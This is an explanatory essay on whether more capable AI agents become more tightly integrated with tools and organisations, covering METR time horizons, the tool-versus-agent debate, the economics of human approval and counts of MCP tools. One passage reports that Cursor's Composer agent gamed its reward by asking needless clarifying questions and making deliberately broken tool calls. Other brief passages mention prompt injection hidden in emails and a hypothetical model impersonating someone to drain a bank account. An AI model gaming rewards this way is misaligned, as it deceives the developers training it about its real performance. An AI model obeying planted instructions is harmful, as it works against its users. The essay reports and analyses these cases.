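# Do more capable AI systems become more tightly integrated with their environments and with other systems?

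## What does it mean for an AI system to be tightly integrated?

In computing, integration means connecting separate systems so that they exchange data and act on one another. An AI system is tightly integrated when it has close ties to the software, organisations and other AI systems around it. For example, a system that reads a company's accounts, pays its suppliers and has replaced the staff who used to pay them is far more tightly integrated than a chatbot in a browser tab, which receives only what its user pastes in.

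AI products have moved some way from the first condition towards the second. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, models were broadly available only as question-and-answer chatbots a couple of years earlier. The company's products now run code, manage files and complete tasks that span several applications. Over the same period, the models became much better at hard tasks. These changes may be a single development, in which more capable systems naturally end up connected to more things. But "more connected" has several meanings, and a system can become more connected in one sense without becoming more connected in another.

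### Models, tools and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it can only produce text, so it can't pay an invoice, even if it writes "I have paid the invoice."

The model needs a tool to do anything further. A tool is a function that looks something up, computes something or changes another system. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one needs. When a tool would help, the model writes a short structured request, called a tool call, with the tool's name and inputs, such as a supplier and a date. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The harness also supplies the tools, the instructions and any memory of earlier steps, and it can contain rules. One of Anthropic's examples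 is a rule that the model must never submit an expense claim until the user confirms it.

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Anthropic describes one that files the receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may not know what the cap is. It can then ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, and use the policy to try again. Unlike older kinds of office automation, the agent takes these extra steps without anyone having scripted them in advance.

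Many tools work through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. For example, an accounting program might accept a request to list all unpaid invoices from a given supplier. APIs are much older than AI agents and each has its own conventions, so developers often had to write separate code to connect each AI product to each outside system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, provides a common format for these connections. Once someone has made a system available as an MCP tool, any agent that follows the standard can call it. Anthropic has since donated MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, and MCP tools have spread widely.

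### Four dimensions and a cost

Integration has four dimensions:

- Reach is the number and kinds of outside systems that an AI system can read from or act on.
- Authority is what the system may change without a person approving the step.
- Coupling is how fast, and with how little buffer, a change or fault in one system affects another.
- Dependence is how much an organisation or service would lose if someone removed the AI system.

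These properties often increase together, but they can also vary separately. A research assistant that can search two hundred databases but can't change any of them has wide reach and no authority. A bank's fraud filter might have narrow reach, watching only a single stream of card payments, yet rank high on every other property, because it blocks cards within a second without being asked and the bank could hardly operate without it. A law firm whose staff draft every letter in a chatbot window depends on the chatbot, even though the chatbot isn't connected to any other system.

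Coupling is the easiest of the four to miss, because it depends on timing more than on permissions. Suppose two agents have identical rights to change the prices in an online shop. The first agent's changes go live at once, while the second agent's wait until morning, and a manager can cancel any of them before the shop opens. Neither agent needs approval, so their authority is the same, but a misplaced decimal point does far more damage in the first shop because nobody has a chance to catch it before it takes effect. Researchers who study industrial accidents worry about tight coupling for much the same reason.

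Somebody also has to build and maintain each link. That person obtains the credentials, sets up the tool, agrees the permissions with whoever owns the data, and repairs the link when the outside system changes. This labour is connection work. Integration requires it, but the amount of work doesn't measure how integrated a system is. A hospital might spend a year on one read-only link to its patient records, while a start-up connects thirty services in an afternoon with ready-made MCP tools. The hospital has done far more connection work, but its system has far less reach. If links become easier to build, effort per link falls while integration may well grow, so anyone who measured integration by effort would get the trend backwards.

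### One invoice, five stages

Suppose a mid-sized firm starts to use AI for its suppliers' bills.

1. A clerk pastes an invoice into a chatbot and asks what the firm owes and by when. The clerk carries everything in and out by hand, and all four dimensions sit near zero.
2. The firm gives the model a tool that reads the accounts system, so that it can check the invoice against the original order. Reach rises. The model still cannot change anything.
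3. The firm adds an action tool, meaning a tool that changes an outside system. The agent now drafts the payment in the bank's software and the clerk releases it. Reach rises again, to a second and more sensitive system. Authority barely moves, since the agent can create a draft but no money leaves until the clerk approves.
4. The firm lets the agent pay sums below £500 unasked. Authority rises, and coupling rises with it, because the clerk's glance at each payment was the buffer. If the accounts hold the wrong bank details for a supplier, small payments now go astray as fast as the agent can make them.
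5. After a year without trouble the firm closes its manual payments desk. Dependence rises steeply, although no permission has changed and no engineer has touched the software.

Some of these steps are easier for the firm to reverse than others. A manager can lower the £500 limit in a minute, but rebuilding a payments desk means hiring people and teaching them a job that nobody at the firm does any more.

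The example doesn't depend on how good the model is, either. A better model would make fewer mistakes, which might make the firm more willing to stop requiring the clerk's approval. But a cheaper connector, a shortage of clerks, or a rival that pays its suppliers faster could have the same effect.

### Three claims

People who say that AI will work its way into everything as it improves are usually making at least one of three claims:

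1. Capability and integration have risen together.
2. A rise in capability causes deeper integration, other things equal.
3. Nobody could automate most cognitive work without close integration. (Cognitive work is paid work whose inputs and outputs are mainly information, so that a person could in principle do it at a computer.)

Usage data and surveys can settle much of the question of whether AI capability and integration have risen together. But both could have risen without greater capability causing tighter integration. Perhaps firms connected their AI systems because MCP made connections easier to build, and would have done so with the older models too. A test of causation would ideally compare two similar firms with the same tools, prices and rules, where only one gets the better model.

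The claim about cognitive work differs because it concerns what full automation would require, whether or not anyone has attempted it. A sceptic can point out that freelance contractors often do good work from a written brief without ever seeing the client's internal systems. If a sufficiently capable AI system could work that way, a great deal of automation might need little reach and almost no authority. Defenders of the claim can reply that most jobs are unlike freelance commissions, so the dispute is about how much they differ.

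### How to measure capability

A system's capability is how hard a task it can complete, and how reliably, when it has the access the task needs. Without the access condition, a model that fails to pay an invoice because it has no login would count as incapable. Every new connection would then count as an increase in capability, and the claim that capability causes tighter integration would be true by definition.

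The best-known measure that meets this condition comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve gives the chance of success as

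p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

where a and b are numbers fitted for each model. The chance equals one half where log t = a/b, and that value of t is the horizon.

The figure measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended, as METR points out. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies among tasks of that length. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

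Time horizons have lengthened quickly. The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. By early April 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, was 12 hours, after METR corrected a calculation error in March. That estimate was already uncertain because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to establish an upper limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

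METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, using a new suite of much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the current value of about a week is best read as an order of magnitude.

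The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another. An error of that size would put a 12-hour estimate anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours. Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30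 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase.

The tidiness of the tasks is a larger problem for the question of integration. METR designs them to be self-contained, well specified and automatically checkable, and compares the result to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that such tasks are extremely unrealistic, and quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, including that the tasks involve no interaction with other agents. Ordinary work also draws on context, meaning information about a particular task, firm or person that a model needs but did not learn in training.

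Results from inside AI companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This roughly implies that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours at most, far short of a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as proof that the benchmark is misleading. Faisal reports that, by Naam's calculation, the horizon for 80% success on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

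Naam makes a good case that a one-week horizon doesn't mean a model can do a week of ordinary work, but his figures don't show why the gap exists. The models may be worse at messy problems, or they may lack the context and connections that an employee has. These explanations have opposite implications for how much integration matters. METR's tidy tasks are useful here because they hold access to context and connections nearly constant, so a longer horizon reflects a better model more than a better-connected one.

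### Strong models with little access, weak models with a lot

People grant access, and they can grant it to any model. In Anthropic's products, the user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends. Anthropic also observes that the same agent has different data access, and different stakes, on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone. The model is equally capable in both places, but its integration differs.

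A weak model can hold wide permissions. A firm could connect a three-year-old model to its email, customer records and bank, and the model's poor judgement would not reduce its access. This might well be more dangerous than giving a more capable model the same access, since attackers can hide instructions in an email or a web page and a poorly defended model may follow them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of how AI could cause catastrophe, makes the general point that a system's effects depend on both what it can do and what people permit it to do, and that quite limited systems can be hard to control once someone connects them to consequential decisions.

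Strong models can also have few outside connections. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation, published on 5 November 2026, which found that Anthropic had built several models over the previous six months that it had not released. Customers therefore could not connect them to anything. Within Anthropic, however, staff who used the most capable of these models estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports are weak evidence of the true gain, but they suggest that Anthropic's researchers would be noticeably less productive without that model.

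## Why would greater capability lead to more connections?

People decide what an AI system can access, so anyone who claims that capability causes integration has to explain why people would connect more capable systems more closely. Several writers have tried to explain this, although the debate began with a proposal to connect such systems less closely.

### Tool AI and agent AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he criticized the institute for assuming that such an AI would act on the world by itself. He proposed "tool AI", which would only give advice. (Here, a tool is a whole AI system, not a function that an agent calls.) His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays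 the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then describes that action, its likely effects and the alternatives to the user, whereas the agent carries the action out. Programmers can usually write the calculation without the execution. Karnofsky thought the tool should be the default picture of very capable AI, because practically all software already worked this way. In his view, a system could become far more capable without gaining any authority.

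The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people want results more than advice. A driver would rather arrive without driving than receive excellent directions. A person who approves every step also slows the system down. Branwen cited Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on how much faster a process can get when only one part of it speeds up. If human oversight takes half of a trading firm's time on each decision, a better algorithm can at most double the firm's speed.

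When a person checks an AI's work, the check takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose a system prepares a payment in 50 minutes and a clerk checks it in 10. Dropping the check would save a sixth of the time. If a new system prepares the payment in 5 minutes, dropping the check would save two-thirds.

This is an argument about speed, though, and a fast system isn't necessarily a capable one. Branwen's history of "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs, fits the causal claim better, because improvements in the programs made the human less useful. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that the programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now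 contribute mainly by preparing openings.

Chess has fixed rules, and a mistake can lose only a game. People may remain useful for much longer in jobs where the goal is vague. Branwen's argument would be doubtful if models kept getting better and human reviewers still improved the results by as much as before.

Karnofsky and Branwen agree on more than their labels suggest. Karnofsky accepted that a tool AI could gain autonomy in collecting data, as its programmers dropped particular steps of human review that had clearly worked. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* similarly wrote that once one of his programs answers a question reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He added that learning to do this safely took long experience and many errors. His programs were also small and he understood the processes they automated,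 which is much less true of a language model.

*Tools want to become agents* gives a different reason to doubt that tool AI would stay a tool. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, the AI is itself one of those resources. It may be better at the work than anyone else involved, so the best plan may well use it. For example, if a firm asked how to pay its suppliers faster, the AI could sensibly recommend that the firm let it make the payments. The firm could still refuse, but it would be rejecting advice it has learned to trust.

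### Does acting make a system more capable?

Branwen also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tool AIs. An agent can always choose to just give advice, so it can match any tool AI, and it can do better whenever acting helps. Branwen adds that this requires the agent to have enough data to learn when to stop acting.

His more practical reason is that an agent can choose what to learn from. Most of a fixed dataset is routine cases, which a system soon predicts well. A system that can act can look for the cases it gets wrong. Branwen imagines a robot arm learning to grip from a record of random movements. The record would contain almost no successful grips to copy, whereas a robot that tries its best guess and adjusts will learn to grip. He also cites AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, and then went from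 professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

However, Branwen counts many things as actions, including choosing which part of an image to examine, selecting training examples and adjusting a network's design. Hardly any of them require access to an outside system. Even AlphaGo's games against itself took place on a simulated board. The argument gives developers a good reason to let AI systems act during training, but it doesn't show that anyone should connect the finished system to outside systems such as a bank's. It is also an argument that acting makes systems more capable, whereas the causal claim is that greater capability leads to more connections.

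For some years, language models seemed to be evidence against Branwen's view, because they had acquired broad abilities by predicting a fixed body of text, much as a tool AI would. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a post written 11 years after Karnofsky's, credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but judged that Branwen was winning, because developers were rushing to turn the models into agents. A commenter on another copy of the post thought that both had been "fairly wrong". The commenter had expected such general ability to require agency, but found that AI was "extremely non-agentic" despite being more general than the tool camp had expected.

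Developers have since trained models to act. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, distinguish three approaches: describing tools in the model's instructions, training it on examples of tool use, and rewarding it for using tools well. The third is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A program scores the outcome of each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts this use of reinforcement learning with earlier uses in language models, which mostly improved single replies.

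*SENTINEL* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, unlike in imitation, the model learns from situations its own actions produce. If it deletes the wrong file, it has to deal with the missing file, which might never happen in an expert's demonstration. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini how and when to use tools. With access to a Python interpreter, o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. OpenAI warned against comparing that score with the scores of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam easier.

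The evidence so far favours Branwen's claim about learning. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a few demonstrations speed up training but that reinforcement learning remains essential for generalisation. His claim would look much weaker if models that only imitated examples did equally well on unfamiliar tasks.

Most of this practice takes place in replicas of real systems. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), one AI agent built 1,827 artificial environments with their own tools and tasks, and another set up tens of thousands more from real software problems on the code-hosting site GitHub. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate tools, and released 73,883 of them. Models trained on the resulting tasks improved on several benchmarks, including some with real APIs. A model can therefore become good at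 using tools before anyone connects it to a real system.

This training makes the finished model more useful to connect, and developers seem to be counting on that. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments over the following year. A company probably wouldn't consider spending that much on practice with tools unless it expected customers to supply some. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page by If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave like agents whether or not their engineers want this. But even a model that behaves like an agent can't pay an invoice unless it is connected to a system that makes payments.

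### The missing feedback loop

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) reaches a similar forecast from active inference, a theory of the brain. According to this theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors, either by revising its picture of the world or by changing the world to fit. For example, someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can change the expectation or put on a coat.

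A language model does the first of these during training, when it adjusts to predict text better. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it also acts, since its words end up on web pages, people carry out its plans and other software runs on its output. But it had no quick way to perceive the effects. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and little of what the previous model had done found its way back. The paper describes three ways in which the loop could close, from loosest to tightest:

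1. Developers train a new model on text that includes the old model's published output.
2. They fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
3. They update the model continuously, using its outputs and the users' responses as the training signal.

The paper predicted that developers would pursue these because models that adapt quickly and act independently would be profitable. Simulated environments don't fully satisfy the forecast, since nothing in them comes from the model's actions after release.

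Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has come much closer. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. Cursor records how users respond to the current version, converts the responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor, which sells the product, reports modest gains from a comparison with live users. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

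The paper also predicted that a closed loop would naturally make models more agentic. But Composer learned at one point to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor changed the reward. It also learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples with broken calls and so never penalised them. This isn't a clean test of the theory, since Composer was learning to earn rewards rather than to reduce prediction errors, but it shows that tighter feedback can teach a model to act less.

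The commercial half of the forecast is easier to test. According to Cursor's post about Tab, most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples, and released a new model every few months. If they could keep doing this without losing customers, commercial pressure to close the loop would be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues expected. If Cursor's method spreads, capability and integration will reinforce each other, because the connection to users improves the model and a better model attracts more users.

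### How reliable does an agent have to be?

Under the system administrator's rule, a program is given the power to act when it is reliable, and a small improvement at each step can make a system much more reliable over a whole task. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99.5% per step, the probability is about 90%.

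Let p be the chance of success, B the benefit of success, L the loss from failure and c the cost of running the system. If nobody supervises it, the expected gain is

pB − (1 − p)L − c,

which is positive when

p > (L + c)/(B + L).

If B = $50, L = $200 and c = $5 (invented figures), the threshold is 205/250, or 82%. A firm would lose about $115 per task on average with the first system and gain about $21 with the second. If it followed this rule, it would give authority only to the second system, even though the job is the same for both.

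But the rule compares unsupervised action with not using the system at all. Usually the firm can also have a person approve the result. Suppose a check costs $10 and catches every failure before it does any harm:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Expected gain, unsupervised | Expected gain, with a $10 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | −$115 | $3 |
| 99% | 82% | −$1 | $26 |
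| 99.5% | 90% | $21 | $30 |
| 99.9% | 98% | $40 | $34 |

When a check is available, the 99.5% system is worth using, but only with the check. Dropping the check makes sense only when the expected loss from failures, (1 − p)L, is less than the cost of the check, which requires p to exceed 95%. Greater capability still leads to authority, but considerably later.

Removing the reviewer becomes worthwhile sooner if the reviewer is careless. A reviewer who catches only half of the second system's failures saves the firm about $9.50 per task, slightly less than the $10 the review costs. Branwen warns that people who oversee good systems lose their skills and check less as they come to trust the answers. A firm might then be right to remove the reviewer even though the agent hasn't improved.

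The loss L may rise above $200 as a system gains access to more tools. In *Nervous About ChatGPT?* (2023), Schneier and Sanders argue that tools for looking things up or calculating carry little risk, that tools for sending messages or moving physical objects carry much more, and that combining the two kinds amplifies the risks of each. They imagine a model that finds a stranger's phone number, records the person's voice, impersonates them to their bank and empties the account, using a simple tool for each step. In the example above, unsupervised use of the 99.5% system is no longer worthwhile once L exceeds about $420. A system given wider access could therefore lose the authority that its reliability had earned.

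Greater capability can also raise L, because people give better systems more important work. If B rises in proportion, the threshold stays at about 80%, but L often grows much faster. An agent that pays a $50,000 invoice saves the clerk about as much time as one that pays a $50 invoice, but sending the money to the wrong account loses a thousand times as much. Better agents might therefore gain authority over many small payments but never over large ones. Some losses have already led developers to restrict access.

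The assumption of independent steps is also wrong, because an agent can respond to the results of earlier steps. OpenAI describes o3 searching the web, looking at the results and searching again if it needs more information. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right but notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes fails on only 0.5% of steps, so it does as well as the second system. Failures also cluster by task, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed. If a firm can tell which tasks an agent always completes, it can safely give the agent authority over those without waiting for a better model. But thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day.

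The calculation predicts that firms will drop approval steps after reliability improves, starting where mistakes do the least harm. Reliability would not be the cause if agents became much more reliable and approval rules stayed the same, or if firms relaxed the rules just as quickly for agents that hadn't improved.

### Pressure from competitors

A firm might grant access because being the last to do so would put it at a disadvantage. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a firm with many people in the loop would be too slow to make money. He connects this to the collapse of Knight Capital, where faulty trading software caused huge losses in 2012, and observes that people can struggle to find such a problem and intervene in time. He sees similar pressure in the American drone programme, which had trouble recruiting and keeping enough pilots to oversee its aircraft.

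Competition can lead a firm to give an agent authority sooner, but the agent's capability still matters. Suppose a rival lets its agents act alone and offers a faster service, so that a firm which holds back loses $30 of business per task. That loss lowers the break-even success rate from 82% to (205 − 30)/250, or 70%. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time would then get authority without having improved. The firm would still do better to refuse the 36% system unless refusing cost it more than $115 per task.

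Karnofsky considered a version of this argument in 2012, when people told him that developers would build agents to gain power before other teams did. He didn't deny that someone might, but he replied that such a person would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, so the right response was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That may be good policy, but it implies that tool AI wouldn't remain the norm without enforcement.

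More recently, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has questioned whether competition is what drives AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* reports that he rejects comparisons with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who held back alone would lose out. He argues that some developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would press on anyway. He was talking about AI development, but a firm might likewise connect an agent simply because it expects to save money.

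The two motives should lead to different behaviour. If competition matters, firms in crowded markets should drop approval steps earlier than monopolies and public bodies that use the same models for similar work. If they all drop them at about the same time, fear of rivals probably isn't the reason.

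## What are deployed agents connected to, and what may they do there?

If people connect AI systems more closely as the systems improve, agents should now have more tools than they did two years ago and more freedom to use them. Two studies provide the broadest public evidence. One counts the tools developers have published for agents, which is mostly evidence of what agents can connect to. The other compares 30 agent products by how much each does before a person steps in, which is closer to a measure of what agents are allowed to do.

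### 177,000 public tools

In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024, when Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and February 2026. The tools came from 19,388 MCP servers, which are small programs that each offer agents one or more tools, usually for a single service such as a calendar. Stein found the servers on GitHub and in Smithery, a directory of MCP servers.

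A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools do things such as edit a file or send an email. People with graduate degrees in machine learning sorted samples of the same tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. The model also matched each tool to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

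To estimate use, Stein took monthly download figures from NPM and PyPI, two public indexes of software packages. These covered 3,854 of the servers.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Monthly downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools, share of use | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (late 2024) | 50% |
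| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with detected AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

The first two rows rise so steeply partly because MCP was only two months old in January 2025. A firm that had already written its own link between a model and its accounting software could republish that link as an MCP server, which would add to the count without connecting anything new. The shares are better evidence that agents' connections have changed, because the growth of the standard doesn't raise them by itself.

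### From reading to acting

Action tools make up 36% of the published tools but 65% of use. Stein had download figures for servers, not individual tools, so the study counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a browser server has 20 tools that act and five that read, while a search server has a single tool that reads. If 100 developers download each, half the downloads go to a server that can't change anything, yet action tools make up 77% of the measured use.

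On NPM, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so a few popular packages can change the result a lot. The action share rose enough that the increase probably reflects a real change in what developers install, but it doesn't mean that 65% of what agents do is action.

*How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's blog post about the study, gives the starting share as 24% instead of the paper's 27%. Both figures appear to measure the share of monthly tool downloads, and both series end at 65%. Neither document explains the difference. Several other numbers in the post also differ slightly from the paper's, including 46 payment servers in January 2025 instead of 47, so the post probably used a different version of the data. The three-point difference is small compared with the rise of about 40 percentage points.

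According to Stein, the rise came mainly from general-purpose tools, which work in an open environment such as a web browser or a whole computer. About 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved action tools, whereas 95% of downloaded perception tools were for a particular service or database. General-purpose servers' share of all downloads grew only from 41% to 50%. This finding is less certain, because human reviewers agreed only 72% of the time with the model's classification of which servers were general-purpose. Their share of published servers stayed near 21% throughout.

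Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports that one supplier, Zapier, which links business applications, offers 30,000 tools across 7,000 services. An agent with a browser can reach even more, because it can open any website that a person could visit. A count of an agent's tools can therefore badly understate its reach. An agent with only a browser tool may be able to affect more outside systems than an agent with fifty tools for particular databases.

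O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* identifies two browsing tools among the ten most popular MCP servers. Browsing is popular partly because many services have no usable API. It is often an inefficient way to get information, since an agent may have to read several web pages to find what a single API request would return.

### Software first, then money

Agents' reach has grown mainly in software development and other IT work, the field in which the people who build agents work. This field accounts for 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads. Business and finance tools are the next largest group, at 18% of tools but only about 5% of server downloads. Anthropic's studies of its own customers show a similar concentration in software and IT.

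Stein used an O*NET survey to estimate how much harm a mistake could do. The survey asks workers how strongly their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools belong to occupations in the middle of the scale, such as systems administration. The ratings describe whole occupations, but the tools in high-stakes occupations usually handle lower-stakes tasks. For example, medical tools can process images but can't authorise prescriptions.

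Finance has more action tools in high-stakes occupations than the general pattern predicts. The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold in 13 months. The UK AI Security Institute post reports over 1,200 of them in January 2026 and notes a concentration in cryptocurrency tools, whose transactions may be impossible to reverse. Stein's scale of payment autonomy goes from viewing an invoice to creating a payment link, then paying through a company such as PayPal, and finally sending the money directly.

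These ratings describe what the tool allows. A cryptocurrency tool that holds the wallet's private key can send money as soon as an agent calls it, but the agent's harness may still require the user to approve every call.

### Agents that help to write tools

AI agents increasingly help build the tools that agents use. Stein looked for traces of AI coding agents in the first month of each server's development, such as a line crediting Claude Code as co-author or a configuration file for the code editor Cursor. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 55% in January 2026, according to the institute's post, and to 62% in February, according to the paper. Claude was the most likely assistant for 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

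The method misses a good deal of AI help. Stein ran the documentation of 197 projects through a commercial detector of AI-written text, which flagged 85 of them. The search for traces had found only 24 of those 85. The measured rise may also be steeper than the real one. Code that a developer copies from a chatbot leaves no trace, while coding agents often sign their work automatically, so a developer who switched from a chatbot to an agent would appear to have started using AI.

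A trace of AI help doesn't show that nobody chose the project, reviewed the code or set up the accounts. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the conclusion in the institute's post that human developers no longer limit how fast new tools appear. Stein notes that agents might eventually write tools on the spot for a single task and never publish them. The number of public tools could then fall while agents' reach kept growing.

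### What downloads leave out

A download shows that someone installed a package, perhaps only to try it, but not whether an agent ever called the tool, how often, or whether a person had to approve the call. Stein therefore warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are testing rather than what companies use routinely.

The two indexes also miss many connections. They exclude remotely hosted servers, the ready-made connectors in products such as Claude, and the unpublished links that companies build for their own systems. A bank's connection between an agent and its customer records would almost certainly be missing. Public tools can still be an early sign of wider use. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own products.

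Downloads also can't measure how much users depend on a server. A student who installs a payment server for a weekend project counts as much as a shop that can't process refunds without one.

### Counts from later in 2026

Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, found 696,291 tools on 123,069 public servers in May 2026 (*Automation's Early Footprint*, 2026). It searched seven directories, so the difference from Stein's total reflects a wider search as well as three months of growth.

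Only 2.6% of these tools could carry out an entire O*NET task by themselves, and 419 of 923 occupations had no tools at all. The 2.6% figure is a poor guide to how much work agents can do, because an agent could complete a task by using a dozen smaller tools in turn. Cohere found that many of the unmatched tools handle parts of familiar tasks.

For 65 occupations, Cohere also compared the tools with a survey of which tasks experts thought AI could do and which tasks workers wanted to automate. Developers had built tools where experts thought AI was capable, regardless of what workers wanted automated. This fits the idea that capability leads to connections. But work that people already do in software tends to be both easier for a model and easier to connect, so the comparison can't show whether capability or ease of connection explains the pattern.

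Downloads of MCP's software development kits, the code that programmers use to build servers and agents, have also grown quickly. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol* reported over 97 million downloads a month in December 2025 for two programming languages. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that the monthly figure had passed 400 million by July 2026, and Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026) cites the company as saying it had passed 700 million by November. The later totals may cover more languages. A programmer's automated tests can also download the same kit many times a day, so the totals don't measure the number of users or connections.

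Claude made more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP connectors in early 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a Japanese report on a talk by MCP's co-creator David Soria Parra. This shows that agents use the connections heavily, but the figure comes from the company that sells Claude and doesn't separate calls that read data from calls that take actions.

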